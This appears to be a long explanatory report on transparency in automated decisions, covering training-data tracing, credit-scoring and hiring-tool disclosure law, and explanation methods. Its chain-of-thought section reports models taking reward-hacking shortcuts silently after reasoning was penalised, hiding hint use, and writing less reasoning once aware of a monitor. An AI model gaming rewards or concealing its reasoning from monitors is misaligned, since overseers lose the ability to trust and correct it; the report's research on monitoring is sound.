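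1. The researchers prepare an index in advance. They sort every position in the training data by the text that starts there, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find a phrase, the program looks in the middle of the list, sees whether the phrase belongs before or after that point, and repeats this with the remaining half. For 4.6 trillion tokens, 43 halvings are enough.
2. When a user asks about an answer, the program finds the longest stretches that occur word for word in the training data.
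3. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, since almost any answer contains "one of the". It multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch. Two tokens that each make up 1% of the data score 0.0001, while two that each make up 0.001% score one in ten billion. The program keeps the lowest scores, about ten stretches for an answer of 200 tokens.
4. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how many relevant words they share with the whole conversation.

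This takes about five seconds. If a chatbot tells the loan applicant that "lenders disregard a missed payment after eighteen months", and OLMoTrace finds the same words in an old forum post, she has good reason to check the claim elsewhere.

She does not know whether the post caused the answer. It did so only if the model would have been less likely to give this answer without the post in its training data. The model may have been trained on the same claim in a thousand other wordings and would have repeated it anyway. It could also have put the sentence together from common phrases. Or the real source could be a Spanish web page that shares no words with the answer. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or as evidence that it is true.

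### Estimating which examples made a difference

The direct way to find out whether a training example affected a model is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for every document would be far too expensive with a large language model. *Influence functions*, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics to machine learning in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining.

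Suppose the lender predicts its loss on a new loan by averaging its losses on three old ones: €200, €400 and €900. The prediction is €500. Without the €900 loan it would be €300, so removing that record lowers the prediction by €200. An influence function estimates this change as follows:

1. It measures how strongly the record pulls on the parameter. An average is the number that minimises half the squared error, and the slope of that error for this record is the prediction minus the actual loss: 500 − 900 = −400.
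2. It divides by the curvature, which is how strongly the other data resist a change. In this example the curvature is 1.
3. It divides by the number of records, 3, which gives −133.
4. It converts the change in the parameter into a change in the output. Here the parameter is the output, so the estimated change is −€133.

The estimate is far from the true −€200 because removing one of three records is a large change. The exact calculation divides −400 by 2, the number of records left. With 1,000 records, the estimate would divide by 1,000 instead of 999, and the error would be negligible.

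For a model with many parameters, the same steps give

effect of removing example i on the output ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇Lᵢ

Here n is the number of examples, ∇Lᵢ contains the slope of example i's error for each parameter, H contains the curvature for every pair of parameters, and ∇f shows how the output responds to each parameter. A model with a billion parameters has a billion billion pairs, so researchers have to approximate H.

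In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied such an approximation to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The most influential passages often shared words with the output in small models, but in larger ones they were more often related in meaning, and sometimes in another language. A search for matching words would miss many of these.

In 2024, Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google compared keyword search with their own influence method, using a model of 8 billion parameters. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a given fact, but the influence method was better at finding passages that affected the model's answers. They measured that effect by training the model briefly on each retrieved passage and checking how much more likely the correct answer became.

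Influence scores are estimates. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found in 2020 that they can be unreliable for deep networks, whose loss has much less regular curvature than that of a simple average. The scores can also mislead when the data contain duplicates. If a hundred web pages repeat the same false claim, each may get a low score because removing it alone would change almost nothing, even though together the pages caused the model's mistake.

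Even a correct score explains only part of an output. The applicant might learn which old loans lowered her score, but not what in her application made them relevant.

### The case against releasing everything

The privacy objection is the hardest to answer, because nobody can take back a dataset once people have copied it. In 2025 Rachel Hong and colleagues examined 0.1% of CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. They found thousands of images with personal information, including passports, credit cards and job applications, and estimated that the whole set contained hundreds of millions. The images were already online, but a collection makes them much easier to find and reuse. The researchers could discover the problem only because the data were open.

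A developer can give outsiders some access to its training data without publishing all of it. It could let approved auditors search the data on its own computers, or tell people whether a text they already have is in the set. One participant in the forum discussion *Training data access* notes that developers may find it hard to meet a duty to release data, but can always meet a duty to disclose information about it at some level of detail.

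Copyright gives developers two further reasons to keep training data secret. Publishing a dataset of books means distributing the books, which may be illegal even if training on them was not. Authors can also use the published dataset to find out whom to sue. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had downloaded. Rightsholders can reply that the risk of being sued is a poor excuse for hiding a possible infringement, and the EU summary is expressly meant to help them enforce their rights. But voluntary disclosure exposes honest developers to lawsuits that secretive ones avoid, which is a good argument for requiring all developers to disclose the same things.

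The third objection is commercial. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI described its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company also argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a campaign page in support of the law, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. This does not fully answer xAI, because a selection can be valuable even if every item in it came from someone else. The EU's compromise is more persuasive because it requires more detail about public datasets, which rivals can download anyway, than about licensed ones.

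Supporters of openness can also point to Apertus and OLMo, whose developers disclose far more than the law requires and still produce working models. But both come from publicly funded or non-profit organisations, so they show that openness is feasible but not that a company could afford it. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, argues in its *xAI v. Bonta* brief (2026) that large companies control what the public can find out about systems that increasingly shape online life. That supports requiring some disclosure even at a commercial cost, though it does not show that the novelist needs the whole dataset, since an index she could search for her own books would answer her question.

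## How can a system's role in a decision be disclosed?

Someone who had a lender's formula, its threshold and all its borrower records still could not tell whether the software rejects applicants automatically or only advises a loan officer. The lender's managers decide that in their office rules, and they can change it without changing the software. If several lenders buy the same software, even the supplier may not know which of them let it reject applicants automatically.

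Information about a system's role therefore has to come from the organisation that uses it. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Lindley and colleagues, 2024) calls this procedural transparency and separates it from system transparency, which concerns a system's inner workings. The paper is about software that works out which employees know about which subjects, but the distinction applies just as well to a lender. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out a right to an explanation, also lists the system's role as a separate item.

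### Screening, scoring, recommending and deciding

The lender could use its formula in at least four ways.

| Role | What the software does | What happens to the applicant with 22 points |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Picks out the cases that go forward or get a closer look | Her file goes to a team that checks risky applications |
| Scoring | Supplies a number for someone else to interpret | An officer sees "22" beside her payslips and makes up his own mind |
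| Recommending | Proposes an outcome | An officer sees "refuse" and accepts or rejects it |
| Deciding | Produces an outcome that takes effect without anyone's approval | She gets a refusal within a minute |

Labels for a system's role can mislead. An employer may say that its software only screens applications, but if nobody reads the ones it drops, the software has decided those cases. An outsider learns more from the threshold, what staff see, who may override the software, and how often they do than from the label.

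An officer who sees only the word "refuse" has little to disagree with, whereas one who reads the file before seeing the score can form their own opinion. The rules on overriding the system matter just as much, since any officer may be able to do it, or it may require a manager's signature and a written reason. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work. The lender would create one if its head office routinely cancelled its officers' overrides.

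A system can also have different roles for different people. Suppose the lender automatically refuses everyone who scores below 25, sends applications scoring from 25 to 39 to an officer with a recommendation to refuse, and approves the rest. The applicant with 22 points is refused by the software alone. If she gets the missed payment removed from her record, her score rises to 37, and an officer has to look at her file. The statement "Our software supports our loan officers" would be true of this procedure but not of her refusal, because no officer was involved in it.

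### When staff reverse 20 refusals in 1,000

Now suppose an officer handles every case. In one year the software recommends 1,000 refusals, and officers reverse 20 of them. The lender can truthfully say that a human makes the final decision, even though 98% of the recommended refusals stand.

That figure alone does not show that the officers rely too much on the software, because they would also seldom override it if its recommendations were good. Readers also need to know how many recommendations were wrong and whether the officers reversed them. The three lenders below all have the same override rate. A refusal counts as wrong here if the applicant would have repaid.

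| | Wrong refusals among the 1,000 | What the officers reversed | Share of wrong refusals caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 20 | All 20 wrong refusals | 100% |
| Lender B | 200 | 20 of the wrong refusals | 10% |
| Lender C | 20 | 20 correct refusals | 0% |

The officers at lender A do their job perfectly. Those at lender B miss 180 mistakes, and those at lender C would do better if they never overrode the software. Both kinds of failure occur in practice. Sterz and colleagues cite research on people who accept an automated result instead of looking for information themselves, and on people who override accurate results because they trust their own judgement too much.

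A lender cannot easily tell which of the three it resembles, since the people it refuses never get the chance to repay. But it could collect better evidence than the override rate:

- It could pick 100 of the 1,000 files at random and give them to officers who do not see the score or the recommendation. If they approved 15, one would expect about 150 approvals in 1,000, compared with 20 when officers see the recommendation.
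- It could lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, and see how many repay.
- It could plant files with obvious mistakes, such as an income with a zero missing, and count how many the officers catch.
- It could record how long officers spend on each file. Someone who takes 40 seconds over ten pages of documents has not checked much.

The blind review would show that the recommendation changes officers' decisions, but not that it makes them worse, since the formula may predict repayment better than the officers can. The random loans would help to settle whether it does, at some cost to the lender.

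Publishing the override rate for different scores would also help. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants scored between 35 and 39, and all 20 reversals came from this group. Officers would then have reversed one in five refusals near the threshold and none of the other 900. An officer therefore seems very unlikely to override the refusal of the woman with 22 points.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's Court of Justice had to decide what role a score plays when one company calculates it and another uses it. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers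 made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice.

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example if the person has explicitly consented. The German credit agency SCHUFA said that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions, which would have put it outside Article 22.

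The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) rejects that account, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The concept of a "decision" is broad enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness, and SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that "in almost all cases" a bank refuses to lend to a consumer whose score is too low.

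The judges also considered the consequences of ruling otherwise. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but OQ might have been unable to get it from either company. She could not have claimed it from SCHUFA, which would not have counted as making a decision, and the bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The ruling makes the legal status of a score depend on how its buyers use it. In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Nathan Genicot points out that the same score could be a decision if one bank uses it as its only criterion but not if another treats it as one factor among several. SCHUFA has to inform people before it processes their data, so it would need to know in advance how each customer will use the score. One solution Genicot suggests is to treat every credit score as a decision. He compares this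 with the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however a lender uses them.

German courts have since disagreed about who must prove the score's influence and how much proof is enough. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that the score determines what lenders do unless SCHUFA can show otherwise, and awarded a claimant €3,000. The court in Leipzig thought an abstract risk of such influence was enough. SCHUFA announced appeals. The higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg require concrete evidence that the score determined the particular refusal, and have dismissed claims that lacked it. Their position is consistent with the Court of Justice's ruling, which left the question of fact to national courts. But it means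 applicants must prove how a bank makes decisions internally, while the bank holds the best evidence, such as its override rate for applicants with the same score.

A regulator can get that evidence more easily. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian case from 2025, in which an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and rejected it about a minute later. The data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part in the rejection. It prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring the customer for automated decisions without the customer's consent. It accepted the supplier's own automated check as necessary for entering a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for saying too little about it.

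OQ's case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which ruled in November 2025 that SCHUFA had not properly explained her score, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. Germany has also written a new legal basis for scoring, which applies from November 2026. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, explains that people can demand a human review and contest the result if a score was decisive for a contract. To use these rights, people still need a way to find out whether the score was decisive.

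### What public registers ask

Registers are meant to make a system's role in a decision public before anyone has to sue to learn about it. Britain and the Netherlands have registers for government bodies, while New York City requires employers to publish information on their own websites.

| Scheme | Who reports | Which systems it covers | What it asks about role |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Mainly central government | Tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly | How the tool fits into the process, what it tells staff, how often they use it, what humans decide and review, how to appeal |
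| Dutch algorithm register | Public bodies | Mainly high-risk AI and other algorithms with a marked effect on people | The purpose and effect of the algorithm, and how humans can intervene |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Hiring and promotion tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it | Almost nothing beyond the fact that the employer uses such a tool |

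The British questions come closest to covering the facts that determine a system's role. To answer them, the lender would have to say whether officers see the score, the recommendation or both, and what they can do in response. But none of the three schemes specifically covers how often staff override the system. An agency could write "a human makes the final decision" under the heading for human review without disclosing whether staff override the system in 2% of cases or 40%.

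The Dutch register grew partly out of a scandal over childcare benefits, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The authority used a risk model to screen applications and select some for officials to check. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials did not learn why the model had given an application a high risk score. A register entry that mentioned only "human review" would have been accurate but would not have disclosed that the reviewers lacked this information.

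Both registers have had large gaps. The British government made its standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but a parliamentary committee that examines public spending counted only 33 published records in January 2025. In a 2024 survey by the Netherlands Court of Audit, 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems, of which 5% were in the register. A citizen who searched the register and found nothing had therefore learned very little. The gaps do not mean that the organisations broke a rule, because registration was largely voluntary and some of the systems were still experiments.

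### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023, after two delays. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it.

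Whether the law applies depends on the tool's role. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer does one of three things:

- it relies on the tool's output alone
- it gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- it uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

The law covers a tool if an employer gives its score a weight of 34% and gives an interview and a written test 33% each. If the employer changed all three weights to a third, hardly any candidate's result would change, but the law would no longer cover the tool unless the employer used its score to overrule other conclusions. The employer has to work out the tool's role to know whether the law applies, but does not have to publish it.

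In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested how much job seekers could find out. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
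|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Employers put the documents in page footers, FAQs and drop-down menus. Students who failed to find an audit clicked through 19 pages on average. The employers in the study tended to hire university graduates, so the results might differ for warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

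For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking for every audit they could find, and collected 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits from only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. In 86% of the audits, they could not find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires. In 62%, they could not find the job the employer used it for, which the law does not require.

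The audits also provide little information about the tool's effect at a particular employer. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. Employers also set different thresholds, but for tools that produce scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants rather than using those thresholds.

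Comparing how often men and women score above the median can hide a large difference in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The *impact ratio*, which is the women's rate divided by the men's, is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 are men and 5 are women, the interview rates are 15% and 5%, and the ratio is 0.33. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. A candidate who read the published audit would see only the first ratio.

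The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the audit, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department. They also repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published bias audits and found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance, where the department had found one.

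These 17 were in documents that anyone could read, so the department had missed problems even where employers had disclosed something. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. Interviews should help establish a tool's role, which an official cannot learn from a table of impact ratios. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to enforce laws more aggressively in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff.

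### When organisations judge whether they are covered

In New York, a low number of published audits is not enough to conclude that many employers are breaking the law. An employer that has not published an audit may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool only plays a supporting role, or may have done an audit and kept it secret. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because they do not know how many the law covers.

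Employers' replies suggest how much depends on this judgement. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, and 26 replies are too few to generalise from. One of the others said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Students also found statements on some employers' websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That is not enough to exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that is given more weight than any other factor.

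Employers have good reason to decide that they are not covered. A published audit with bad results could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, which may cost the employer far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that equally, or employers with worse results may have withheld them to avoid lawsuits. Gerchick and colleagues found worse results in their larger collection, where 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

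Some employers disclose more than they think they have to. One published a bias audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. Careful employers may look worse than secretive ones, because only their figures can be criticized.

Government agencies face a similar choice when they report on themselves. New York State asks its agencies to list their AI systems, but New York Focus found that the list omitted several high-profile programs. New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026). When the Comptroller criticized the city, a spokesman pointed out that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That is progress, but without an independent count, nobody can tell what share of the city's tools the report covers.

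One remedy would be to require organisations to explain why they think they are exempt. An employer would have to state which tools it uses in hiring, what each one does, and why it considers a tool outside the law. Anyone could then report a missing statement as a breach, and a false statement would be easier to punish than silence. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, which could also hold these statements.

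Requiring an entry for every spreadsheet that sorts applications would burden small employers with paperwork for trivial tools and make the important ones harder for readers to find. A short form could limit the burden by covering only the threshold, what staff see, who can override the tool and how often they did so last year. An employer that doesn't know how often staff overrode the tool has probably never checked whether its human reviewers make any difference.

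## How are explanations produced, and how much disclosure do they need?

Someone explaining the lender's formula can simply show it. A neural network has no formula simple enough to read, so people have to produce the explanation another way, often after the decision and with a separate program (a *post-hoc* explanation). They can estimate how much each input contributed to the output, look for a change to the inputs that would have altered it, trace the calculation inside the network or, with a language model, read the reasoning it writes before answering. These methods require very different access to the system. Any of them can give an unfaithful explanation, one that doesn't match what actually produced the output.

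### Dividing a score among the inputs

*Feature attribution* gives each input, or feature, a share of the credit or blame for an output. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP.

An attribution needs a baseline to compare the case with. Suppose the lender's applicants average 5 years in their job, an income of €40,000 and 0.4 missed payments. Their average score is 20 + 20 + 12 − 6 = 46. The applicant scored 22, so the method has to divide the 24-point gap among these three factors.

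| Input | Applicant | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | 4 × (2 − 5) = −12 |
| Income | €30,000 | €40,000 | 3 × (3 − 4) = −3 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.4 | −15 × (1 − 0.4) = −9 |
| Total | | | −24 |

This is easy because the formula only adds things up. Suppose the lender also takes 10 extra points off anyone who has both a missed payment and less than three years in the job. The applicant now scores 12. For simplicity, compare her with one person who has 5 years in the job, €40,000 and no missed payments, and who scores 52. If we turn that person into the applicant one fact at a time, the order matters:

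- If we change the job first, it costs 12 points, and the missed payment then costs 25.
- If we change the missed payment first, it costs 15 points, and the job then costs 22.

The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. That makes −17 for the job and −20 for the missed payment, with −3 for income in every order, and the three add up to the gap of 40. In general, the value for input i is

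φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among other applicants. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so programs usually sample them or use shortcuts for particular types of model.

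Anyone who can run the model on many altered applications and has records of the comparison group can calculate all this without the parameters or the code. A researcher with a sample of applicants could do it if the lender let them query its software, but the applicant, who has only a single score, could not.

The choice of comparison can change which factor looks most important. A letter that gives the applicant −15 for her missed payment and +8 for her two years in the job compares her with someone whose values are all zero, and it makes the missed payment look like her main problem. If she is compared with the average applicant instead, her short time in the job matters more than the missed payment. Both explanations are accurate, but she could not tell from either one that the other existed.

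Mixing one person's facts with other people's also produces applicants rarely found in reality, such as a trainee with 30 years in the job. A complicated model may give odd results for them, and the attribution then partly reflects behaviour that affects no real applicant. LIME, another popular method, has a different weakness. Baum and colleagues describe it as building a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases close to the one being explained. If the imitation is poor, the explanation describes the simple model rather than the complex one.

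Even a plausible attribution is weak evidence that a model is any good. For *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Sebastian Bordt and three colleagues trained a model that distinguished malignant from benign breast tumours with 96% accuracy. They then trained the same kind of model on random labels, and its accuracy was 36%. The two models' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

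An attribution also can't include anything that isn't an input to the model. In an example from the same paper, a program that is given a patient's age but not whether he smokes may give his age as the reason for a disease that smoking caused.

### Looking for a change that would have altered the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a similar case that would have had a different result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in 2017, partly because a system's owner can give them without disclosing its internal workings. The applicant is 18 points short of the threshold, and a search program would find several ways to gain those points.

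| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 37 | Refusal |
| Five more years in the job | 42 | Approval |
| €60,000 more income | 40 | Approval |
| No missed payment, and one more year in the job | 41 | Approval |
| No missed payment, and €10,000 more income | 40 | Approval |

The program normally looks for the smallest change that works, but someone has to decide how many euros count as the same size of change as one year. If the program counts how many facts change, five years and €60,000 tie, because each changes one fact. If it divides each change by how much applicants typically differ, say four years and €20,000, five years counts as 1.25 and €60,000 as 3, so it picks the five years.

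An attribution explains why the applicant scored worse than other people, but she needs a counterfactual to know what would have got her the loan. The missed payment accounts for 9 of the 24 points that separate her from the average, yet removing it would not reverse the decision. A large enough rise in her income would reverse it by itself, although income accounts for only 3 points. A letter that lists only "main factors" could lead her to confuse what lowered her score with what would have got her the loan.

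Producing a counterfactual requires less access to the model than producing a Shapley value, since many search methods only need to run the model. A counterfactual is also much easier to check, by entering the altered application and seeing whether the decision changes. If it does, the explanation is true of the model, but it may still mislead by omission. An applicant told only that she needs five more years in her job might give up, when she could have had the missed payment corrected and asked for a raise.

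A counterfactual explanation can also go out of date. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on a public dataset with 20 facts about each German borrower. The models were about equally accurate, at 76% and 74%. For a typical borrower on whom both models agreed, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. If the lender replaces its model during the applicant's five-year wait, she may well be refused again.

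### Tracing the calculation inside a network

*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to find out which steps a network actually takes. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's smaller models. Their procedure went roughly as follows:

1. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's inner calculations. It consists of millions of *features* (here meaning internal patterns, not inputs), each of which tends to become active for something recognisable, such as Texas.
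2. They gave the model a prompt and worked out which features became active and how strongly each one affected the others and the answer.
3. They dropped the weak connections and grouped related features by hand until they had a diagram that a person could read.
4. They tested the diagram on the original model, by suppressing or replacing a feature and checking whether the answer changed as predicted.

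When the researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The diagram showed an intermediate step, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than an attribution provides, because the researchers changed the supposed cause inside the model and got the effect they expected.

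Another of their examples concerns how far a model's own account can be trusted. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out its last digit, and combined the results to get 95. When they asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

The researchers reported that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even a good diagram covered only part of the calculation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of work. The readable network might also reach the same result as the original by a different route. Testing the diagram on the original model reduces but does not remove this risk. People also still have to choose the labels for the features.

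This method needs more access than any other. Researchers must have the model's weights and be able to record, and preferably change, the values inside the network while it runs. Only Anthropic and those it gives access can do this with Claude. Anyone with the skill can try it on an open-weight model, and Anthropic released tools for this in May 2025. If the lender used an open-weight model to read applications, an outsider could trace how it handled an invented application. To trace how it handled the application that was refused, the outsider would also need the applicant's file and the lender's instructions to the model.

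### Reading the reasoning that a model writes

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Anyone who has the text can read these steps without special tools, though some companies show customers only a summary. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, recommends checking the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The paper also warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and that later development choices could make it less useful.

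The written steps can help a model reach its answer, but they are not a record of its calculations. Researchers can test whether the steps are faithful by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model uses it without mentioning it. When Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one.

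Training can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any model the company released, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. A shortcut here is a way of getting a good grade without properly doing the task. According to figures quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% rarer. The share of shortcuts the model took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

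The 61% counts words, not shortcuts, so it should not be read as an improvement. If the signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it took silently rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the penalties, the model wrote about shortcuts roughly as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. One small run is limited evidence, but Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

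A well-meaning lender could make the same mistake by penalising its language model for mentioning postcodes. The model might then leave postcodes out of its reasoning but still base its decisions on them.

Newer models also need written reasoning less. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before their release, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties which make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are doing so faster than the Institute's researchers had expected, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the results:

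- Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models the Institute had tested before was about 6 minutes.
- Recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to. They still find it hard to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- Some models write differently when they suspect an audience. In its own tests, OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching.

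The second result comes from tests with explicit instructions, and the Institute has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use. The Institute still considers monitoring worthwhile, particularly for tasks that require a lot of reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI published a paper titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, but the trend since then has been towards more control, which is bad for monitoring.

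The company's later study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), suggests that it will continue. Models that predict text better in pretraining can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write. According to the study, these are imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model. Developers' measurements may also have gaps. Cheng points out that nobody noticed Gemini 3.1 Pro's unusually strong control over its reasoning when it was released, because the test did not exist yet.

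A loan officer can read an application and weigh a few facts in minutes. Loan decisions differ from maths problems, but a model that can do 40 minutes' worth of competition maths without writing out its steps probably doesn't need to write anything to decide on a loan. The reasoning it does write may therefore have little to do with the result.

### Explanations that give reasons

Written reasoning resembles the explanations people give one another, such as "I refused her because she has missed a payment." Baum and colleagues want decision software to come with explanations of this kind too.

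In an example from Baum and colleagues, Herbert, a human resources manager, ranks April among his top three candidates, but the hiring software does not. He likes her Yale grades, work experience and foreign language, but he knows that these don't settle whether she belongs there. The software may be biased against April, who is a Black woman, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary, and Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not fully responsible for it. If he overruled the software whenever they disagreed, there would be no point in using both.

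To resolve the disagreement, Herbert needs to know which information the software used, whether each item counted for or against April, and how much. He may then find that the software used incorrect information about her work experience, or that it used the same facts he did but weighted them differently.

A counterfactual is less useful to Herbert. Suppose he learns that the software would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale to admit her. The software may only have denied April the credit it would otherwise give her for Yale, or it may have counted the bribe against her integrity. Herbert might accept one of these reasons and reject the other, but he can't tell from the counterfactual which one applied. An attribution might not settle this either, since it could give one number for Yale and another for the bribe without showing how they interact.

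One objection is that software has no reasons. A loan officer who refuses a loan because of a missed payment considers that payment a reason to refuse, whereas a neural network multiplies and adds numbers, which may not amount to reasoning. Baum and colleagues concede that there may be no decision process "in the relevant sense", but they define a reason functionally, as information that plays a certain role in determining the output. Software can have reasons in this sense without being aware of anything. Even where no reasoning process exists, one can still interpret the system's behaviour from outside, for example with a simpler model that gives similar recommendations in similar cases. They add that the reasons people give for their own actions are often simplifications too.

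Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend a similar view in *The Reasons of AI Systems*. They start from the premise that people use AI systems because the systems work so well for them, and argue that it can be fitting to explain the outputs by the systems' own reasons.

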